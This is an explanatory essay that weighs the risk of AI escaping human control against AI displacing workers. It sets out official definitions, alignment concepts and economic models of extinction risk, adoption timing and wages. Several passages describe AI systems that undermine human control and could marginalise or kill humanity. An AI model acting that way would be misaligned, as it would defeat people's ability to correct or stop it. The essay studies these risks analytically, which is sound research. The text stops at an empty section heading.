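# Whether AI Serves Human-Centred Goals, and How That Concern Compares with AI's Effects on Jobs

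## What human-centric AI means and what is being compared

Human-centric AI, also spelled human-centred AI, is artificial intelligence built and governed to put human rights, needs and wellbeing first. Governments have used the phrase in official texts since 2019, and computer scientists use it for a way of designing software. Hardly anyone opposes putting people first, so the disagreement is about which failure would matter most. Some researchers and officials worry mainly that AI systems could escape human control and kill or disempower people, while others worry mainly that AI could take people's work.

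### The official wording

In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. It contains what are usually called the OECD AI Principles. Member governments updated its definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the principles more broadly in May 2024. The preamble calls for policy that promotes "a human-centric approach to trustworthy AI". Under the principles, everyone who builds or runs AI should respect "human-centred values", which include equality, freedom, dignity, personal autonomy, privacy, fairness, social justice and labour rights.

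The OECD recommendation addresses both human control of AI and AI's effects on work. Under Principle 1.4, people should have the means to override, repair or retire an AI system safely if it risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. Recommendation 2.4 calls on governments to secure a fair transition for workers through training, social protection for those who lose their jobs to AI, and access to new job openings. The document does not rank one concern above the other. It is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

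The control clause may be more modest than it looks. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a blog post on the 2024 revision, says the principles deal with "tangible AI risks" such as cyberattacks, misuse and privacy violations, while the OECD handles "hypothetical scenarios" separately through horizon scanning. The post adds that the drafters preferred specific terms like "human-centred values" to "ethics", because ethics vary between cultures. By the time of the revision, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the principles.

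The EU went further and wrote the phrase into binding law in its AI Act, which it has since amended. According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the Act's purpose is to improve the EU's internal market and promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 1 does not define "human-centric". The nearest thing to a definition is in the preamble, where *Recital 6 Human-centric technology* (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) describes AI as a "tool for people" whose ultimate aim is to increase human wellbeing. Article 1 does not list employment among the things to be protected, though the fundamental rights it covers include several for workers.

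### AI that extends people's abilities

Long before governments took up the phrase, computer scientists had the narrower idea that machines should extend what people can do instead of replacing them. In 1960 J.C.R. Licklider of MIT hoped for a close partnership of brains and computers that would think as no human had before. The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces this tradition through the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart to Ben Shneiderman, whose work it treats as the fullest modern version.

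Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a ten-level scale that engineers had used since 1978. At the bottom the human makes every decision, and at the top the computer decides everything and ignores the human, so more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman proposes measuring the two separately and, for most complex tasks, aiming for high levels of both. A digital camera, for example, handles light and focus automatically while the photographer decides what the picture will be. The exceptions include airbags, which have to fire before anyone could approve it, and pianos, which people want to play themselves even if automation would be more efficient. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the 737 MAX, because Boeing left an automated flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

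This is a standard for the relation between a tool and its user. A designer can infer little from it about how many users an employer will still want to pay once the tool works well.

### Three questions inside one phrase

The term "human-centric" therefore conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether a system does what its developer intends, whether the developer's aims match the public's, and whether the resulting economy leaves people better off.

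Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals that the people responsible for it intend. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish direct from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of its effects on others. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. In one hypothetical example, Ted builds a tool to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the training data because he wants to avoid racial bias. The tool infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are still biased, so it lacks direct alignment. In another, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. It succeeds but also makes them more polarised, and Mark changes nothing when he finds out. His system has direct alignment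 but lacks social alignment.

Much technical work on alignment is about Ted's problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined alignment as making AI systems pursue what "the people building them are seeking to achieve". *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient, quotes this definition and identifies those people as private companies, most notably OpenAI and Anthropic. A company's aims can drift from the public's even without bad motives. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example: a user wants meaningful connection, the recommendation system measures this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue.

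Machine translation shows that the economic question can have a different answer from the others. A translation app does what its developer intends, and most of the public wants it because cheap translation is useful to almost everyone. But Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, report that employment of professional translators in the United States has fallen modestly as these tools have improved, and that forecasters expect it to fall further. The result does not leave people who translated for a living better off. If the same thing happened across many occupations at once, and no comparable work appeared, most people might not be better off either, even if every system worked as its developer intended.

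Progress on alignment could make this worse. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a tool meant to replace a worker has to be nearly flawless, because no one is there to catch its mistakes, while a tool meant to help a worker can be useful even with many faults. So making AI more reliable, a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to do, also removes one practical obstacle to replacing people with it. Solving the control problem would therefore not solve the jobs problem, though this is not an argument against alignment research.

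### The terms of the comparison

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Loss of control occurs when people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems. It could lead to an existential catastrophe, but need not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, uses a narrower definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and getting control back is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, such scenarios vary in severity, and some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity".

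Definitions also differ on how people might lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both AI systems that actively undermine human control and people who passively hand it over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on the active kind and covers some of the passive kind under human autonomy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the more basic complaint that many writers on the subject never define control, and argues that people could lose it through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. The choice of definition affects the comparison with jobs, because an economy that gradually stops needing people might be an example of loss of control under a wide definition but is unrelated to it under a narrow one.

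On the economic side, displacement means people losing work because AI now does their tasks. Automation means AI doing a task in place of a person, and augmentation means AI helping a person do it. (Shneiderman uses "automation" more loosely, for anything a machine handles by itself, so his camera can be highly automated and still augment the photographer.) Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the economists' usage with electricians. An electric cable stripper helps an electrician do her existing job faster, while a robot that installs cable takes over the job. Fibre optics and ethernet created new cabling work that required new expertise.

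Augmentation does not always benefit workers. If electricians all become faster and demand for wiring doesn't grow enough, the price of the work falls and their pay can fall with it. Acemoglu and colleagues call only technologies that create new tasks unambiguously "pro-worker". *The Mirage of Pro-Worker AI via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, cites an objection from the economist Joshua Gans that it is contradictory to want technology both to expand people's expertise and to make it more valuable, since expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues accept part of this objection. They class tools that let novices do experts' work as ambiguous, because the novices gain and the experts face more competition.

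Exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much of it people already use AI for. Writers often mistake it for a forecast of job losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are highly exposed. That estimate counts tasks that AI could complement as well as tasks it could perform alone, so a highly exposed job might disappear or become better paid.

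### How the comparison became a public argument

In 2023 the argument spread from specialists to the news. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and almost 34,000 people signed it. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, and the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the preamble, in which the organisers said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most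 severe risks and that they hoped to "open up discussion".

Critics replied that harms already happening deserved priority. *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) argues a version of this case, citing documented harms such as an Amazon recruitment tool that was biased against women and a tool for predicting reoffending that was biased against Black defendants. It traces much of the fear of extinction to sensational coverage and poor knowledge of AI. Two of the three authors work for Holistic AI, an AI governance company. The paper also cites forecasts that put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, and 3% among AI experts, and it calls the threat low. Extinction is unlikely on these forecasts, but a 3% chance that everyone dies is still enormous by the standards people apply to other dangers,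 so the forecasts don't settle which concern should come first.

Some critics claimed that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Researchers have since tested this claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, in experiments on opinion.

### What AI can do at the end of 2026

AI systems are far more capable than they were in 2023. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, carrying out long series of steps on a computer with little supervision, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, which is now out of date, but it also noted that the length of task agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Use at work has spread quickly but unevenly. The same report states that 30% of US workers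 were using general-purpose AI at the end of 2024 and 46% by the middle of 2025. It also cites separate US figures, much lower overall, in which reported use ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

### Five points of comparison

Loss of control and displacement differ in kind, so a single ranking would hide most of what matters. Five points allow a fairer comparison.

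- Size of harm. The worst outcome of losing control is the death of everyone. For displacement, economists' predictions run from limited effects on total employment to large falls in both wages and employment if AI comes to outperform people at nearly all tasks.
- Probability. Experts disagree about whether loss of control is even plausible. Nobody disputes that AI can displace some workers, and the argument is about how many, and whether new work will replace what they lose.
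- Timing. Displacement can begin with tools already on sale and build up gradually. An active loss of control would require several advanced capabilities working together, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the evidence so far as concerning separate components of that ability, observed in certain scenarios.
- Reversibility. The strict definition of loss of control makes it close to irreversible from the outset, which settles part of the comparison in advance: a failure that people manage to correct drops out of the category. Earlier waves of automation brought serious hardship to displaced workers, followed in the longer term by strong wage gains for many. Whether AI will repeat that pattern is uncertain, and studies of retraining have mixed results.
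- Who bears it. Extinction would spare no one. Displacement falls unevenly, and several studies in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* find employment declining among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations while older colleagues in the same occupations hold steady or gain. The owners of firms that build or use AI may profit from the same change.

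## Models that weigh extinction risk against economic growth

Economists compare death with lost income by looking at what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of about this size when they write safety rules. Economists can use the same value to compare a risk of extinction with faster growth or lost jobs, but the answers depend heavily on a few assumptions, some of which nobody has measured.

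### When to stop using a risky technology

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) models a society that chooses how many years, T, to use advanced AI. During those years, consumption per person grows at rate g, from c₀ to c = c₀ × exp(gT). Using AI also carries a risk of human extinction at a rate of d a year, so the chance of surviving all T years is exp(−dT). To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk come at once, after which each person consumes c forever if humanity survives.

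Let u(c) be the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from a year of consuming c, with death counted as zero. Society chooses T to make expected wellbeing as large as possible:

exp(−dT) × u(c₀ × exp(gT))

Population size and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the choice. One more year of AI adds g × c to consumption. Each added unit is worth the marginal utility u′(c), so the benefit is g × c × u′(c). The cost is a probability d of losing u(c). At the best stopping point, the cost equals the benefit:

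d × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by d × c × u′(c) gives Jones's rule:

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/d

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth g/d years of consumption, and then stop. Society reaches that point because people will give up more consumption for an extra year of life as they grow richer.

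For the United States, Jones spreads $10 million over 40 remaining years of life, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, starts at about 6. Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, compared with 2% historically, and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk, g/d, is therefore 10, so society should use AI until v rises from 6 to 10.

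With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If today's consumption is set to 1, v(c) = 6 + log c. This reaches 10 when log c = 4, or when consumption has grown about 55-fold. At 10% growth a year, that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that period is 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%. Under these assumptions, society should accept that risk in exchange for being 55 times richer if it survives.

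The result changes sharply if the value of extra consumption falls faster as consumption rises. Economists measure the speed of this decline with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c (the 7 makes v equal 6 today) and v(c) = 7c − 1. v reaches 10 when c = 11/7, a rise in consumption of only 57%. At 10% growth a year, that takes about 4.5 years and carries a 4.4% chance of extinction, which Jones rounds to 4%.

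Curvature matters so much because 7 − 1/c can never exceed 7, and it is already 6 today. Infinite consumption would raise people's wellbeing by only a sixth, while extinction would eliminate it. Someone choosing between today's living standard forever and a gamble on infinite wealth should therefore refuse the gamble if the chance of extinction is above one in seven. Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) has no upper limit, so a large enough gain in consumption can justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that implication unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses values of γ above 1.

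The other inputs can change the answer just as abruptly. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/d falls to 5, below the starting v of 6, and society should never start using AI at any of these values of γ. With logarithmic utility, doubling the risk changes the recommendation from 40 years of use to none. The starting value of v is also uncertain. In a 2025 paper, Jones puts US consumption per person at $56,000, which would lower v to about 4.5, and a 2% risk would then no longer rule out using AI.

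Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far more cautious results with similar utility functions. They ask what chance of immediate extinction is worth accepting if AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a 3% discount rate, the answer is about 45% for logarithmic utility and 0.28% when risk aversion is 1.5. (Their text gives the second figure as 0.0028%, but their results table has 0.0028 as a probability, which is 0.28%.)

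I would put less weight on the 0.28% than on Jones's figures.

The reason is that the models value being alive differently. Jones sets this value to match what people pay to avoid risk. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with 6 years in Jones's model.

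### If AI also lengthens lives

In the second model in Jones's paper, society takes a single gamble when it adopts AI. If everyone survives, growth is 10% a year instead of 2%. In one version, AI also halves the death rate from other causes to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI use at a 1% yearly risk | Resulting chance of extinction | Largest one-off risk worth taking for growth alone | Largest one-off risk if AI also halves mortality |
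|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for one-off risks) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the model, even cautious people accept large risks in exchange for longer lives, because extra years of life keep adding to utility after extra consumption adds almost none. The model treats death from cancer and death caused by AI as the same loss, so only the total risk of death matters.

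The high figures depend on assuming that AI would bring a very large medical gain and that the only choice is to adopt it now or never. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better if safety work can lower the risk. As a rough estimate, if AI would cut yearly mortality by half a percentage point, each year of delay would result in extra deaths equal to about 0.5% of the population. A year's delay would still save lives on balance, even counting only people alive now, if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point.

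In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of existing people and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Since everyone now alive will die without radical medical progress, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. For many settings of the model, the best course is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. In the forum discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objects that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. A reply defends the calculation as one component of a more complex moral view, without claiming that it is correct by itself.

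### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much of their income they should spend on making it safer. Jones starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, but doesn't claim that this was the right amount. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

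The amount worth spending also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, there is a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives once, after ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP each year. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable.

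Jones then runs the model 10 million times, drawing the uncertain inputs from wide ranges. Recommended spending to reduce the risk averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is at least 1% in about 65% of runs and zero in 33%, where the risk is tiny or spending barely reduces it. Allowing initial risks of up to 10% raises the average to 20.7%.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the paper's value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the baseline, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The mismatch appears to arise because the model bases the reduction in risk on ten years of spending but the cost on only one year of lost consumption. If the cost included all ten years, the baseline would justify no spending unless the initial risk were above about 2.4%.

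Jones also gives a rougher estimate of 1.8% of GDP, which assumes only that 1% more spending would cut the risk by 0.01% of its size. The same correction reduces this to about 0.2% of GDP a year. That would still be more than $50 billion a year in the United States, so there is still a case for substantial spending, but the headline figures look much too high.

### The case for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. The possible harms they list include mass unemployment, disinformation and cyberattacks, so their model is relevant both to AI's effects on jobs and to whether AI serves human-centred goals.

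In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power. Society learns about the risk by waiting, because each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely. In a numerical example, the probability of an eventual disaster starts at 20% and falls to about 8% after 20 years without one.

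A sector should adopt the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. The least dangerous sectors therefore adopt first, and adoption speeds up later as confidence grows. In the example, half of the sectors that have adopted can't switch back after a disaster, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

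In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, even though the household is indifferent to risk. Faster growth makes an irreversible disaster larger, and it also makes future output so valuable that a short delay sacrifices little in comparison. Their case for caution comes from irreversibility and the chance to learn, rather than from the curvature of utility, as Jones's does.

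The result holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth justifies faster, but still gradual, adoption. This matters for jobs because AI could put many people in a sector out of work and still produce more than they lose. The model also fits extinction poorly because it measures all damage in units of output.

Firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that charge firms for the rest, or a ban on using the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Regulation also has drawbacks. Gans (2024) cites research in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

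Society might also learn less from waiting than Acemoglu and Lensman assume, because some dangers show up only when people use a technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model learning that comes both from the passage of time and from use of the technology. They find that the best protection against the worst case is for the regulator to cap how much a technology can grow in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. The cap works even if the firm knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm.

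A complete pause can increase total risk if it starts too late. In a scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), computing power keeps growing while an AI lab pauses, so the lab later passes through the dangerous levels of capability faster and spends less time exposed to each. A 12-month pause at the start lowers total risk, but one that begins after about month 13 raises it, because the lab spends the year running a more dangerous model.

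### Job loss on the same scale

The value of a statistical life can also convert lost earnings into an equivalent risk of death. The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast.

Suppose AI displaces 10% of workers, and each loses two years' pay at $65,000 a year, or $130,000. The average loss across all workers is $13,000. At $10 million per life, that is equivalent to a 0.13% risk of death for every worker. A 1% risk of extinction costs $100,000 per person, nearly eight times as much. AI would have to displace about 77% of workers, at the same loss each, to match it.

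The figure of two years' pay comes from research on earlier layoffs. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records to follow men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Discounted at 5% a year, their losses over the next 20 years equalled 1.4 years' earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years' if it was above 8%. Using these figures in the illustration gives an equivalent risk of death of 0.09% to 0.18%.

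The men in the study were under 50 and had held their jobs for at least three years, according to NBER's research summary *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss* (2012), so they are not typical of everyone who loses a job. Davis and von Wachter note that many job losses, perhaps most, involve little financial loss or hardship, so the study may overstate the typical loss. But it could understate the losses caused by AI. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) studied workers displaced in the Great Recession and found that their earnings fell mainly because their hourly wages fell and recovered slowly at best. They trace much of the loss to skills or job matches that the workers could not carry over. A worker whose employer closes can sometimes use the same skills elsewhere, but if AI does the work more cheaply everywhere, those skills may lose their value.

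The illustration also treats the job losses as certain and temporary. If AI permanently ended paid work for everyone, each person would lose $1.3 million in pay over 20 years, before discounting. Unless people received income in some other way, that loss would be equivalent to a 13% risk of death, an enormous harm even by the standards of extinction risk.

### Objections and replies

Nobody knows the probabilities these models need. Jones calls the yearly risks in the 2023 paper "completely made up", and experts' estimates vary widely. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that life is so valuable that action makes sense as long as the risk is "there and not zero". This is too strong, because in Jones's own 2025 model a risk of 0.1% justifies no spending. The 10 million simulations show only how the answer varies across the ranges Jones chose, so the share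 of runs that favour spending is not the probability that spending is right.

Jones's models also treat everyone as one representative consumer, so they can't show one person losing a job while another gains. If AI moves $65,000 a year from a translator to a shareholder, average consumption stays the same and the models show no harm, or even a gain if total output also rises. My illustration has the opposite fault, since it counts the workers' losses but leaves out everyone's gains.

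Economists can respond by giving more weight to losses among poorer people. With logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone who consumes a tenth as much, so moving it from the poorer person to the richer one destroys 90% of its value. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the same transfer destroys 99%. The curvature of the utility function that makes gambling with extinction less attractive therefore also makes job displacement look worse. Growiec and Prettner include aversion to inequality in their general framework but leave it out of their calculations. Jones considers differences in wealth and concludes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on AI because they have more to gain from growth.

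Lost pay also leaves out much of the value of work. Davis and von Wachter cite evidence that displaced workers have worse health and higher mortality, and that their children achieve less. Scholars Strategy Network's *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad* describes a Canadian study in which children whose fathers had lost a job earned 9% less than their peers as young adults. Some of these harms can be put on the common scale. If displacement raised a worker's risk of death by one percentage point, that would add $100,000 to the $130,000 in lost pay. Purpose and status are harder to value in dollars, as is the anxiety of people who keep their jobs but fear losing them.

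The weight given to future generations can change the comparison more than any of this. Extinction would prevent all later lives, while most displaced workers' losses end within a lifetime or two. In Jones's 2025 model, counting just one future generation the size of today's population raises the baseline recommended spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. In the 2023 paper, the effect of discounting the future less depends on whether AI also reduces mortality. When AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 2, discounting less cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves mortality, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer.

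Even for people alive today, extinction may be worse than the sum of individual deaths. The models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones recognises that many people would reject this, and that rejecting it could justify more caution. Growiec and Prettner add that humanity can recover from individual deaths through reproduction, but not from extinction.

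They also doubt that a planner acting for everyone will make the decision. A few political leaders and heads of AI companies may make it instead, and they could be unusually willing to take risks or feel that competition leaves them no choice. Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps going because slowing down alone would not remove the danger. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

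## How job loss and loss of human control are connected in theory

Some theories connect job loss to loss of human control, although economists who weigh extinction against growth usually treat job loss as a separate harm. Governments and firms listen to people partly because they need their work, so if AI made that work unnecessary, people could lose influence as well as pay. Whether this could happen depends first on how automation affects the value of labour.

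### When automation raises or lowers pay

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a set of tasks that firms assign either to labour or to capital, which includes machines and software. Automation moves tasks from labour to capital. This reduces the share of income that goes to workers (the displacement effect) but also raises output, because the machines do the work more cheaply (the productivity effect). Total pay is labour's share multiplied by output, so automation can raise or lower it.

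Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output. Workers do 60% of the tasks and, in the simplest version of the model, receive 60% of the income. Automation then cuts their share to 50%. Workers' total pay was 60 and is now half of the new output, so it rises only if output grows by more than 20%. If output grows by 10%, their pay falls to 55. If output grows by 20%, their pay stays at 60, while capital owners' income rises from 40 to 60.

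The worst machine for workers is therefore one that is barely cheaper than they are, because it displaces as many people as a much more productive machine would but adds very little output.

New tasks have the opposite effect. If output grows by 10% and new kinds of work bring labour's share back to 60%, total pay rises to 66. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and the historical evidence for it is strong. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. The job title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000.

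But new tasks can arrive late, or go to people other than those who lost work. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early 19th century, and wages recovered only when railways, offices and new industries created better-paid work. In the United States since 1980, automation has mostly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often require far more education. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower US employment growth in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They infer these effects from industry data rather than observing the tasks directly.

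### If machines could do every task

New tasks have helped workers because machines couldn't do them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that this would continue under artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task humans can. They argue that new jobs only recombine basic tasks that people already do. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what output to aim for, writes an instruction, reads the answer and judges whether to try again. A machine that has mastered all the basic tasks can do any new job as soon as it appears.

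Their model ranks basic tasks by complexity, which they interpret as the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do everything below a certain level, and the level rises over time. The tasks also depend on each other, so when machines make most of them cheap, the ones that only people can do become the bottleneck and wages rise.

Wages stop rising when investment doesn't keep up with automation. People can concentrate on the tasks machines can't do if there are enough machines to cover all the others. Otherwise, people do some of the same tasks as machines, and a worker earns only what a machine would earn for the same work. The model economy starts with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, and machines can do 61% of tasks. Without further investment, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do about 82% of tasks (4.6 divided by 5.6). The paper's parameters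 imply that wages would then be about 64% lower than at the start.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year but never reaches zero | They keep rising, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
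| Aggressive AGI | Every task after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very quickly, but a long tail remains for people | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stagnate. The scenarios take their dates from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 guess that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts.

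In the model, wages collapse under full automation however much people save. This follows mainly from the assumptions that human tasks have a maximum complexity and that nobody prefers a person to a machine that does the job equally well. Korinek and Suh relax the second assumption and find that wages could keep growing if societies reserved enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people.

Like Jones's models, this one has a single representative household. That household owns all the machines, so its income rises even as its wages collapse. In reality, households with little capital would depend on others to share the gains.

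### Why firms may replace workers anyway

The Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that such dependence would be hard to escape. Workers have bargaining power partly because they have useful knowledge that employers can't own. Once a firm turns that knowledge into software, the firm can own and copy it and do without the worker. A government could still redistribute the income, but the recipients would have little leverage if those who control the technology later decided to keep more of it. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass for a human. He cites free trade as a precedent, in which economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners reneged as they gained power.

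Brynjolfsson also argues that replacing people creates less value than extending what they can do. In his example, if engineers had automated all the work of ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, pots and carts, but nothing close to modern living standards or health. The example works only if automation is limited to existing jobs, because AI that could also do research might invent new products itself.

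Firms can profit from replacing workers even when augmenting them would be better for society. Suppose ten workers each earn $100,000 a year at a very profitable firm, and each could produce and earn $80,000 elsewhere. A machine can do their current work for $900,000 a year. If the firm replaces them, it gains $100,000 a year and the workers together lose $200,000. Society is $100,000 worse off because it spends $900,000 on a machine to free up labour worth $800,000 elsewhere.

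Economists call the extra $20,000 that each worker earned a rent. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn rents, and note that this can be profitable even if it lowers total productivity. Managers in conflict with a union may also want to depend less on its members.

Taxes add to the incentive to replace workers with machines. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37% on labour income and 20% on long-term capital gains, and a firm without employees pays no payroll taxes. Researchers find copying a human ability an attractive goal because people have already proved that the task is possible. Managers find it easier to give one task to a machine and measure the savings than to redesign the business.

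These incentives are real, but it is less certain that they have caused too much automation overall. Acemoglu and colleagues believe they have, but acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist and that their own assessment is informal.

### Proposals for pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues make nine proposals for encouraging AI that creates new work for people. Several rely on the government's buying power. Public insurance programmes pay for 43% of US health spending, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Agencies could therefore buy tools that help nurses and teachers do more advanced work, though the agencies would need to hire people who understand AI. Research grants and prize competitions could pay for tools that private developers neglect.

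The tax proposal would set the same marginal tax rate for hiring and training people as for buying equipment and software. Antitrust enforcement would make room for developers whose business doesn't depend on selling automation. Workers would have a say in how employers use AI and stronger legal rights over the expertise that companies use to train it. Looser licensing rules would let a nurse practitioner with good AI tools do some of a doctor's work.

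In one encouraging example, a delivery platform in China added a chatbot that makes phone calls for couriers with hearing impairments, which closed the gap between their customer ratings and those of other couriers. Similar technology can also be used to control workers. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks with the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They suspect the two differ little technically, and say they cannot predict which approach employers will prefer.

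That makes it hard for a government to decide what to subsidise. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, also wants more equal outcomes but objects that the proposal never makes clear what pro-worker AI is. AEI adds that a technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that no plan can direct. Both objections count more against picking particular tools than against the tax proposal, since a government can tax labour and software equally without predicting which tools will help workers.

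### Job loss as a failure of alignment

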